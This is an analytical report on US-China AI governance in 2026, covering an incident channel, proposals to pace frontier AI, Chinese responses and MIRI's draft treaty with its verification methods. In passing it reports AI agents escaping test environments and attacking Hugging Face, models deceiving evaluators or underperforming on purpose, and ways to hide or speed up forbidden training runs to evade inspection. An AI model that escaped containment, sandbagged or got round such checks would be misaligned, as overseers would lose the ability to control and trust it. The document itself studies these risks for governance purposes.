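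Someone in Washington would then have to contact someone in Beijing. The White House has not named the agencies responsible and, InfoCom notes, gave no date for the channel to open. Triolo expects each side to need technical staff, perhaps at the existing safety institutes. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would want news of an incident that touched nuclear command systems to reach both presidents quickly, which would presumably be unnecessary for an incident at a hospital.

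Even with all this in place, the time needed to trace an attack would be a problem. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. With a similar delay in the Chengdu case, Chinese officials might spend a week responding to an attack on a hospital from American servers without knowing the cause. Xiao had warned in May that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A channel would at least let Beijing ask Washington about the attack, and let Washington reply that it was investigating but did not yet know the cause.

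The two governments also have not said what a report must contain. Chinese engineers repairing the hospital's network would want the agent's logs and details of the software flaws it used. This information would also show them how a leading American model attacks a network, so American officials would want to send as little as possible. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A government that attacked deliberately would also be tempted to report the attack as an accident, and the published terms give the recipient no way to check.

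Even a perfect report would come after the harm, and the agreement would not require the company to stop the test, let alone stop training the model. The channel would be worth having because it could reduce the chance that an accident turns into a conflict, but both countries would still be building larger models.

### Bessent's speech and the limits of the agenda

Bessent described the dialogue most fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.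 In Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from Russian state media, he says the work has already begun "by establishing a new dialogue", meaning that the two sides had begun setting up the talks.

Testing before release is the closest thing in these official texts and statements to a rule on frontier development, but it still falls some way short of one. It would not restrict training or internal use. Bessent spoke of exchanging practices, so neither country would have to delay a release if the tests went badly.

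The Initiative and the Action Plan do not limit training, and neither do the announced terms of the Lima, Beijing and Washington agreements or the functions that member states describe for WAICO. China has written a compute threshold into a draft export rule, so a lack of technical knowledge does not explain the omission. Training limits may have come up in private, but no public account mentions them.

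### Shenzhen, and what remains for the G20

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Both were warm in public, but the American government had tightened its controls on AI chips three days earlier. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the rapprochement as still fragile.

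The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement. In one, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes. In the other, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the second might allow the drone and forbid only a large strike. Negotiators would have to choose between them in a treaty, and the choice would matter a great deal to the armed forces of both countries.

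The Chinese account does not mention the agreement. Global Times (2026), relying on Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. Xi may have agreed to Bessent's point in the meeting, which would fit what he has said for years. But for now the only evidence of the agreement is one side's report of a conversation, which makes it weaker than the nuclear statement of 2024.

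It is also unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. VOA had reported that the next round was likely around or during the APEC summit. The presidents did discuss AI there, and either government could count this as the promised exchange. But by early December there appears to have been no public report of a separate session with named delegations and an agenda, or of the incident channel starting work. Specialists had modest expectations for the dialogue. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Officials could have held that conversation without announcing it.

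As of early December, the presidents expected to meet again in the middle of the month at the G20 summit in Miami. They will have to divide their time between AI, tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told Ng that it is much easier to show results on farm trade than on AI. In the interview in which he reported the military agreement, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

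## China's answer to the 2026 calls to slow frontier AI

The most detailed proposals for slowing frontier AI in 2026 came from American AI companies and their employees, and President Trump rejected them. Most of the Chinese officials and newspapers that responded also rejected the proposals, but they objected more to the terms and to who had made them than to the idea that AI could escape human control.

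### What the proposals ask of China

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The American government was already slowing some releases. Fortune reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6. The letter's 1,224 signatories wanted tools for slowing down more deliberately, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask for a change of pace now. They asked nothing of China directly, but they argue, according to The Decoder, that no single company or country can slow things down alone, so China would eventually have to join.

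Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a fuller proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought even an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the risk, but he did not ask anyone to halt training.

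His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", and work out how to verify compliance.

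In the essay, Amodei asked China to help set a global pace for frontier AI and to let others check that it keeps to it, but he also asked the United States to hold China back in the meantime. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes him as saying that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", but also that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* adds that he called for a crackdown on chip smuggling and on unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he called a worldwide agreement on pace "unlikely".

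Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), keeps this combination. He wants the United States to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and he calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Most of the essay is about American legislation, which would not apply to training runs in China.

The new element is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a Turkish report, quotes the central passage, which proposes that a company with a significantly more capable frontier model could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait considerably. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary that quotes the essay at length, reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days itself,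 except for safety research.

Such a rule would matter most when progress was fastest. With a 90-day wait, a company that produced a much stronger model once a year could use each one for research for at least nine months before the next arrived. If a new one came every four months, the company would have only about a month. It could still train models of any size, so the speed limit is pacing rather than a pause.

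Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had backed Amodei's first essay, published his own on 30 November. Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper relaying the *South China Morning Post*, reports that both men said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and that Altman said this had done real competitive harm. The report does not mention Altman making any request to China.

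### The replies from Beijing

State media answered first, with a Global Times editorial on 13 September that called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" that would use technological barriers to curb China's AI and keep China out of global governance. The editorial also argued that excluding China would raise the risk of loss of control worldwide, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA. It thus treated loss of control as a real danger and a reason to include China.

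The next day China Daily, an English-language state newspaper, called the support from Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared their plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The comparison fits Amodei's plan fairly well, since under it companies in democracies would set standards among themselves, but it fits the employees' letter less well because the signatories asked for an international effort.

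The foreign ministry took different tones on consecutive days. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and serve nobody's interest. On 15 September he said that countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat. His position probably had not changed, because the first day's question was about Amodei's essay and the second day's was about the dangers that AI experts had described. Guo rejected the essay but accepted a good part of its diagnosis. He also said that no country or company could find solutions alone, and that the United Nations should play the main role.

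The essay also appeared a few days after three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. According to KPBS, China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Chinese officials could easily have seen Amodei's proposals against distillation as part of the same campaign, even though he and the White House openly disagreed about slowing AI development.

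None of these replies proposes slowing AI development, though China's leaders do worry that rules lag behind the technology. In June, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Dalian that there could be "serious consequences" if governance failed to keep pace, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. Amodei sees the same gap but wants to slow the technology until safety work catches up, whereas Li wants governments to move faster. A government could in principle try both.

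Outside analysts disagreed about how much this common concern matters. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su, of the research firm Omdia, as saying that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability". Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. Both may be right, because Su is talking about the remedy and Wagner about the list of risks, on which the third edition of TC260's framework does resemble Amodei's essay.

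### Gao Wen, Gong Ke and Xue Lan in Hong Kong

Chinese experts gave more considered answers on 2 December at a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, two days after the second round of essays. Three of them took different positions.

Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount." He argued that regulators should concentrate on making AI systems trustworthy and should not curb progress over any single worry. But he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or independently rewrite their own goals.

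Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute that studies AI development strategy, objected more to the people making the proposal than to regulation itself. He thought evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful figures with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. He also wanted China and the United States to put their new incident channel into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents to report. This is the most practical suggestion in Free Press Journal's account, since neither government has publicly defined an incident.

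Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, sounded more worried. He warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. According to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, he also said that recursive self-improvement had already begun, but he preferred continued attention to how models behave over slowing development. Xue signed the scientists' 2024 Venice statement, which would let states require independent approval before a developer trains a dangerous model further. Because he signed it, he probably objects to slowing the whole field rather than to every delay.

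Not all prominent Chinese computer scientists share Gao's view that development is paramount. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which is more drastic than anything in Amodei's essays. They were not replying to Amodei, and both might dislike his terms.

### The Chinese objection as an argument

No single Chinese speaker makes the whole case, but the replies fit together into an argument with five premises:

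1. The proposal comes from the companies in the lead.
2. A slowdown would fix that lead in place.
3. The proposal's authors also want to deny China advanced chips.
4. Rules for AI need the participation of all states.
5. Engineering and ordinary regulation can manage the risk.

The argument's conclusion is that China should not slow down, but its first four premises do not establish this. If all four are true, China has good reason to reject Amodei's terms, but also to propose better ones. Only the claim that the risk is manageable supports continuing at full speed, so the conclusion depends mostly on that claim.

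The premise about who is asking for a slowdown is true. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an American commentary, that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race" and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slower race. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that the second essay's proposals would let the incumbents write the rules and close the club behind them, which is close to China Daily's own comparison.

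The best reply is that Amodei can be self-interested and still be right, and that Anthropic has made some sacrifices. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and plans to move another 100 employees into safety and security work. Still, six weeks is a small sacrifice for a company with a lead, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that Anthropic kept announcing more powerful models after its September essay. Anthropic's self-interest remains a reason for someone else to set the rules, which Amodei partly accepts, since he asks for legislation and outside evaluators.

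Whether a slowdown would lock in the American lead depends on who slows down. Amodei says that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker. If the speed limit applied only to American companies and delayed their next models by the full 60 to 90 days, one wait would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead. The real loss would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait, but China would still benefit. Trump complained that slowing down would let China overtake the United States, while Global Times has the opposite fear about the same essay. Trump has a point about American rules alone, which would shrink the lead, and Global Times has a point about a worldwide limit, which could preserve it. Only a worldwide limit requires China's consent, so the premise that a slowdown would lock in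 the American lead largely holds.

Amodei's own text supports the premise about chips. He wrote that pacing should keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", so Chinese newspapers did not need to infer a hidden plan for American dominance. Shultz (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that Amodei also told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China". However, China Daily overreaches by treating the three executives as one group on this point, since endorsing a slower pace does not commit Altman or Musk to every measure in Amodei's essay.

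Amodei's defence is that the lead makes a slowdown possible. A company can spend a few months on safety without falling behind if it is a year ahead, but not if it is only a week ahead. This is a good argument to make to Americans, but it gives China no reason to cooperate. To Beijing, the offer means accepting inspections and a common pace while remaining short of chips. The News International reports that some analysts already regard the chip controls as a form of pacing that the United States imposes on China alone.

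The defence also depends on how bad a Chinese lead would be. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He does agree that the United States cannot just stop while China continues. Lorenzo Falcucci makes a different objection in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to The Straits Times. He accepts that the arguments for export controls may be sound, but thinks China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". He would start from what both sides stand to lose. That might improve the tone of a negotiation, but the offer to China would be just as poor if the chip controls stayed the same.

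Other American advocates of slowing down would pause first and negotiate afterward. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so a deal is probably necessary. China could not easily dismiss a real pause as a trick to stay ahead. But Lifland would also look for ways to slow China down if the talks failed, which gives Beijing some reason to be suspicious of this approach too.

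Amodei already accepts that global rules need China, so the disagreement is over when China joins. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the two governments discuss pacing at their talks that September, which would have brought China in early. The Straits Times' *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* describes Beijing's aim as an equal role in setting international standards, which is a fair demand if others expect China to follow them.

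China's stronger claim, that the United Nations should take the main role, is harder to defend on practical grounds. Nearly every country belongs to the UN, but few have a frontier developer. If Amodei is even roughly right about the next year, the UN is unlikely to agree on anything in time. China itself doesn't always wait for everyone, since it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization without the United States, Britain, Japan or India. China has a good case for helping to write the rules, but that case doesn't extend as well to waiting until every country can take part.

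The weakest premise is that engineering and regulation can manage the risk. According to CNA, Chinese officials usually treat AI as powerful but governable. Gong's comparison with aviation supports that view up to a point. However, aviation regulators approve a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers, and they can ground a whole fleet after an accident, as China did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. An AI regulator with the same powers could order the kind of stop that Gong's fellow panellist Gao wants to avoid. Engineers also understand aircraft far better than anyone understands large AI models, and AI models, unlike aircraft, may behave differently when they are being inspected.

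Some of the strongest evidence against this premise comes from two Chinese sources. TC260's 2026 framework says that models can deceive their evaluators, and Xue says that developers may not know when a model will cross a limit. If both are right, regulators could discover a dangerous system only after it had done harm. The News International reports that Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment thinks neither government is prepared for a real loss-of-control incident.

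Yet Amodei is also optimistic about engineering, and writes in his second essay that with the right choices, people can make the risks "very small". He disagrees with Gao and Gong mainly about whether safety engineers can do their work in time at the current pace of AI development. None of the Chinese replies estimates how long the engineers would need, and Amodei's "year or two" is more a hope than a calculation. The premise may be true, but that possibility is not enough to justify continuing at full speed.

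China could also accept part of the plan without settling any of this. Evaluators inside DeepSeek or Z.ai could come from Chinese institutions and report to Chinese regulators. This would slow China's progress only slightly and would not require it to accept American chip controls. China has not proposed this, and relies on standards, security assessments, outside testing and duties for developers.

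### Gao's exception and the speed limit

Gao's exception could help the two sides get past their disagreement, because a system that rewrites its own goals sounds much like one that improves itself. If Gao and Amodei would restrict the same systems, the two sides might agree on a rule even if they still argue about the word "slow".

Chinese laboratories are already working towards AI that improves itself. On 17 September, five days after Amodei's first essay, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere published a road map to recursive self-improvement. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an AI first carries out improvement procedures designed by human engineers, then begins to choose how to upgrade itself, and later decides what new information or experience it needs. In the final stage, it keeps refining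 the methods by which people improve AI. The researchers want verified testing environments to ensure that each update is safe before it is deployed, but they also argue that automating research could give developers a competitive advantage. Z.ai said the same week that it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a US$5 billion fundraising round on its next models and a "fully self-training system".

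The table applies both rules to four cases. Neither rule exists as a legal text, so the answers are interpretations of what Gao and Amodei said.

| Case | Amodei's speed limit | Gao's exception |
|---|---|---|
| A much stronger new model writes code for its successor under human direction | Applies until the wait ends | Probably does not apply |
| A company builds a system to train itself, as Z.ai plans to | Applies if the model is at the frontier and much stronger than before | Unclear, because training itself is what the system is for |
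| An agent escapes a test and attacks another company | Does not apply | Applies |
| A new frontier model changes its own goals while building its successor | Applies until the wait ends | Applies |

The first case is already routine. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, as its designers intended. Gao's exception would let a company continue this work at its own pace, while the speed limit would interrupt it every time a much stronger model appeared.

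The self-training system exposes a gap in Gao's wording. He would restrict systems that exceed their original design limits, but developers choose those limits and could avoid the restriction by setting them more broadly. If Z.ai designs a system to retrain itself indefinitely, the system could become far more capable without exceeding its design. The restriction would then apply only if the system also rewrote its goals, and it might improve its abilities without doing so.

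The exception can also be read extremely broadly. Gao spoke of systems that *could* exceed their limits. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 reportedly got past a British one. If one escape proves that a model could exceed its limits, regulators would have to restrict several of the leading models in both countries. That would be a bigger slowdown than Amodei's, and Gao surely did not intend it. He may have meant only systems that had already exceeded their limits, but then regulators would be acting after the event, and Xue's warning would apply.

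The speed limit is easier to apply because the wait begins when a company has a much stronger model, and nobody has to prove that the model has misbehaved. An agency would still have to decide what counts as much stronger, and a company could divide one large improvement into several small ones to avoid triggering the wait. A model that performed badly on purpose could also look weaker than it was. The speed limit also does not cover dangers outside AI research. It would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, one of the two events that led Amodei to call for pacing.

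The red line that scientists set in March 2024, against self-improvement without explicit human approval and help, may be a better starting point than either rule. Xue and Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, both signed it. It would cover Z.ai's system regardless of what the company's design allowed. It should also suit Gao, because it would not slow ordinary research directed by people. The two governments would still have to agree on how much human involvement is enough, and a company could claim to comply by having an employee click "approve" before each training run.

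## A draft treaty to halt large training runs, and how it would be verified in China

A pause on large training runs already has a full legal text, unlike Amodei's speed limit and Gao's exception. In November 2025 the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American advocacy group, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Two years earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. MIRI's draft is useful for judging whether a pause could work in China, because it specifies how many chips a company could own without reporting them and who could inspect the rest.

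### Limits, registers and penalties

States that joined would forbid any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training above 10²³ FLOP on an existing model. The lower limit for post-training is meant to prevent large improvements to models whose weights are already public. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. The inspectors would review the code and data and check that the developer used only training methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-V3, by now an old model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would have been forbidden.

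These limits would be hard to enforce unless governments knew where the chips were. The draft treaty measures chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025). Each state would submit a register of its clusters within 120 days, listing the location, type and number of chips, and update it every 90 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. The 120-day deadline is inconsistent with an appendix that allows up to two years to find the smallest clusters.

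The draft would also restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, helps developers spread a run across scattered chips, or leads to better AI chips. Work on narrow applications such as drug discovery could continue. To enforce these limits, the two powers would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI's team thinks this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. The main chip companies employ closer to a million people, though far fewer of them do crucial research.

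The United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, which would have to decide by consensus. Each could also veto the Coalition Technical Body, the staff who would keep the register and coordinate inspections. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the draft as a bilateral agreement that other countries would join later. These countries would not automatically get a vote.

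A state accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the state give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft authorises cyberattacks and military strikes on facilities where anyone is developing superintelligence, including in countries that never joined. A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its covered clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

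The consensus rule weakens much of this. If American intelligence found signs of a hidden data centre in Sichuan, the council would have to approve a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. China could block it, just as the United States could block a visit to Nevada. MIRI's team modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. In a council of two, that rule would let either power insist on a visit. The council also needs consensus to find a violation, so it could not rule against either power without that power's agreement. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence and on the threat of acting alone, which the draft permits on "credible evidence".

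### What each limit means in chips and megawatts

How easily someone could hide a forbidden run depends mostly on how many chips it needs. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed, it performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in a 100-day run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then need about 29,000 chips, which would draw about 40 MW at 1.4 kW each, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP over the same period would need about 290 chips and 0.4 MW.

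| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips for 100 days | Power | Main ways to find an undeclared run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 MW | Satellites, power data |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW | Satellites, power data, sales records |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | Sales records, inspections; satellites help a little |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | Sales records, inspections, informants |
| 10²³ | 29 | 40 kW | Sales records, informants |
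| 10²² | 3 | 4 kW | None needed, since the cluster is legal |

The last column follows the draft treaty's appendix on finding chips. MIRI's team thinks intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

A training run above 10²⁶ FLOP needs a facility that satellites can see, while one just above 10²⁴ fits in a large room and uses no more power than many ordinary commercial buildings. The higher ceiling is easier to verify, but the lower one leaves a margin between the smallest violation and a dangerous one, so inspectors could miss some small violations without disaster. Someone who secretly trained a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would probably end up with something weaker than the best models already available for download. To get well ahead,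 they would need a far larger run, which would be visible. The margin would disappear if small runs began to produce strong models.

Large data centres, by contrast, could finish a training run before inspectors arrive. At the same speed, 100,000 chips would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, and MIRI's team, which assumes faster chips, estimates under three. After the council approves a challenge inspection, the host state has 24 hours to grant access, and by then the chips could be back at their normal work. Inspectors would need to check continuously what the chips at these sites are computing.

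A small group could also break the draft's post-training limit with chips it owned legally. By MIRI's figures, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is long enough to discourage most people. But the post-training limit is a tenth of that, and the same cluster would reach it in 73 days, or about six months at the slower speed used in the table. The draft also caps the memory of unregistered clusters, which makes it hard to retrain the largest open models on them, but smaller models would fit.

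### How verification would work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Suppose a company in Hangzhou declares that it spent October running a chatbot in its data centre. Inspectors would have to confirm that the chips ran the chatbot, that the chatbot complied with the rules, that the same chips did nothing else on a large scale, and that the company had no undeclared data centre. A company that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so even perfect monitoring of the declared data centre would be of little use if nobody looked for undeclared ones.

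The search for undeclared chips would start with production and sales records. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors could compare the number of chips that left the factories with the number in the registers and investigate any shortfall. Satellites and power data would help them find large sites, which have big substations, transmission lines and a lot of waste heat. From above, a disguised data centre might pass for an aluminium smelter, which also uses enormous amounts of electricity, but inspectors could tell immediately once they were inside.

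It is much harder to work out what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues describe three technical methods:

- **Network taps** intercept the data that passes between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the work the company declared.
- **Sensors** measure things such as power use, which gives an estimate of how much computing the chips did in total. Inspectors then repeat part of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust, and see whether the results match and the total adds up.
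- **Security features inside the chips** can make sure that a chip runs only approved system software, which keeps a signed record of its activity.

The draft treaty also has a cruder option, in which inspectors could fit a data centre with cables fast enough to run a chatbot but too slow to train one. This relies on training needing much faster connections between chips than inference does, as it did with the algorithms of 2025. Reinforcement learning may make the method less reliable, because a model trained this way spends much of its training time producing answers, as it does in ordinary use. If inspectors cannot tell what a data centre is doing, the draft requires its owner to switch the chips off.

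The remaining methods rely on people. Employees could report a secret run, inspectors could interview staff and compare their accounts, and intelligence agencies could gather information as they already do. These methods can cover all four checks, because a person who knows about a violation may know every part of it. How well the methods work depends on how many people are involved in the cheating, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

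Verification could expose secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal scheme as one that proves a state is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines five families of possible agreements with this problem in mind. According to the abstract published by IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed, the paper makes pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics, which is the right approach for the United States and China. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make agreements credible without requiring governments or companies to reveal their secrets.

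### What exists today

| Method | Usable now? | What is missing | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Largely | Foreign access to records; a count of smuggled chips | Days for large clusters, up to two years for the smallest |
| Satellites and power data | Yes, for large sites | A way to see small clusters | Immediate for large sites |
| On-site inspection | Yes | Trained inspectors, legal access | Depends on the parties |
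| Network taps and sensors | No | Tested devices, computers both sides trust | Unclear |
| Security features in chips | Partly | Protection against a determined state | Two to five years, plus one to four to install |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes | Legal protection; proof that they work | Can start at once |
| National intelligence | Yes | Willingness to share findings | Under way |

The estimate of two to five years comes from a 2024 study that MIRI's team relies on. It applies to features that could withstand secret cheating by a capable government, while less secure versions might take only months. MIRI's team knew of no significant progress by November 2025 and counted the two to five years from then, so the features would be ready to install between late 2027 and late 2030. A pause that began in 2027 would therefore depend on inspectors who live near the data centres, as envisaged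 in the draft.

Some of the technology is further along. The British AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic on a pilot that used chip security features to run safety tests confidentially. But many of the devices do not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that the technical methods could be circumvented until engineers make substantial progress. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* traces the field's beginnings to a paper published in 2020, a month before GPT-3, whereas nuclear inspectors have had decades of practice.

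The size of the runs is a more awkward problem, because Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. At the speed used in the table, 2,900 chips working for 100 days perform 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit. A forbidden run on 290 chips could be too small for these methods to detect reliably. Sensors have a margin of error, for example, and a small run in a huge data centre could fall within it. The methods suit a ceiling of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP much better than MIRI's, unless the parties accept, as suggested above, that they will miss some small violations.

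### A fixed limit and better algorithms

MIRI's team assumes better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a rate within the range Bengio and colleagues cite. The table shows what would happen to a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP at that rate.

| Years after the start | What a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP is worth in today's terms | Chips needed for 100 days to match today's 10²⁶ run | Power |
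|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9,600 | 14 MW |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,100 | 1.5 MW |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 360 | 0.5 MW |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 120 | 0.2 MW |

After a little over four years, a company could legally train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. Inspectors would lose their margin for detecting a secret run sooner. At the start, a secret run to train such a model would need enough chips to be visible from space. After one year, it would need just under the 10,000 chips that intelligence services can probably find, and after three years, about the number that MIRI's team is unsure could be found.

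The council could lower the limit by two-thirds every year. To maintain the same assurance, it would also have to lower the maximum size of unregistered clusters. Starting from 16 H100-equivalents, that threshold would fall below one after three years and to 0.2 after four. MIRI says an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so by then inspectors would need to register good home computers. MIRI's team doubts this is feasible and considers it morally undesirable.

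This is the best argument for restricting research, which otherwise looks like the draft's most extreme provision. If the restrictions only halved the rate of progress on a logarithmic scale, the four years would become more than eight. But restrictions on research are much harder to verify than a compute limit, because a few people with ordinary computers might find a better training method without anyone outside being able to tell. The draft treaty cites one estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress at once. In an online discussion of MIRI's limits, one participant thought it possible that superintelligence needs only about 27 hours on a single H100. No inspection system could prevent that, and the participant advised making a plan that does not depend on preventing it.

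The draft's approach to inference has also become weaker since 2025. MIRI's team left inference mostly unrestricted because existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing AI research much by themselves. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's new code. Under the treaty, a company could keep running such a model, and inspectors would have to determine whether it was writing tax software or improving a training algorithm. The team warned that a delay would make this monitoring harder, but the abstract of the July 2026 conference version still describes the plan as technically sufficient if states adopted it "today".

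### Chinese chips, smuggled and home-made

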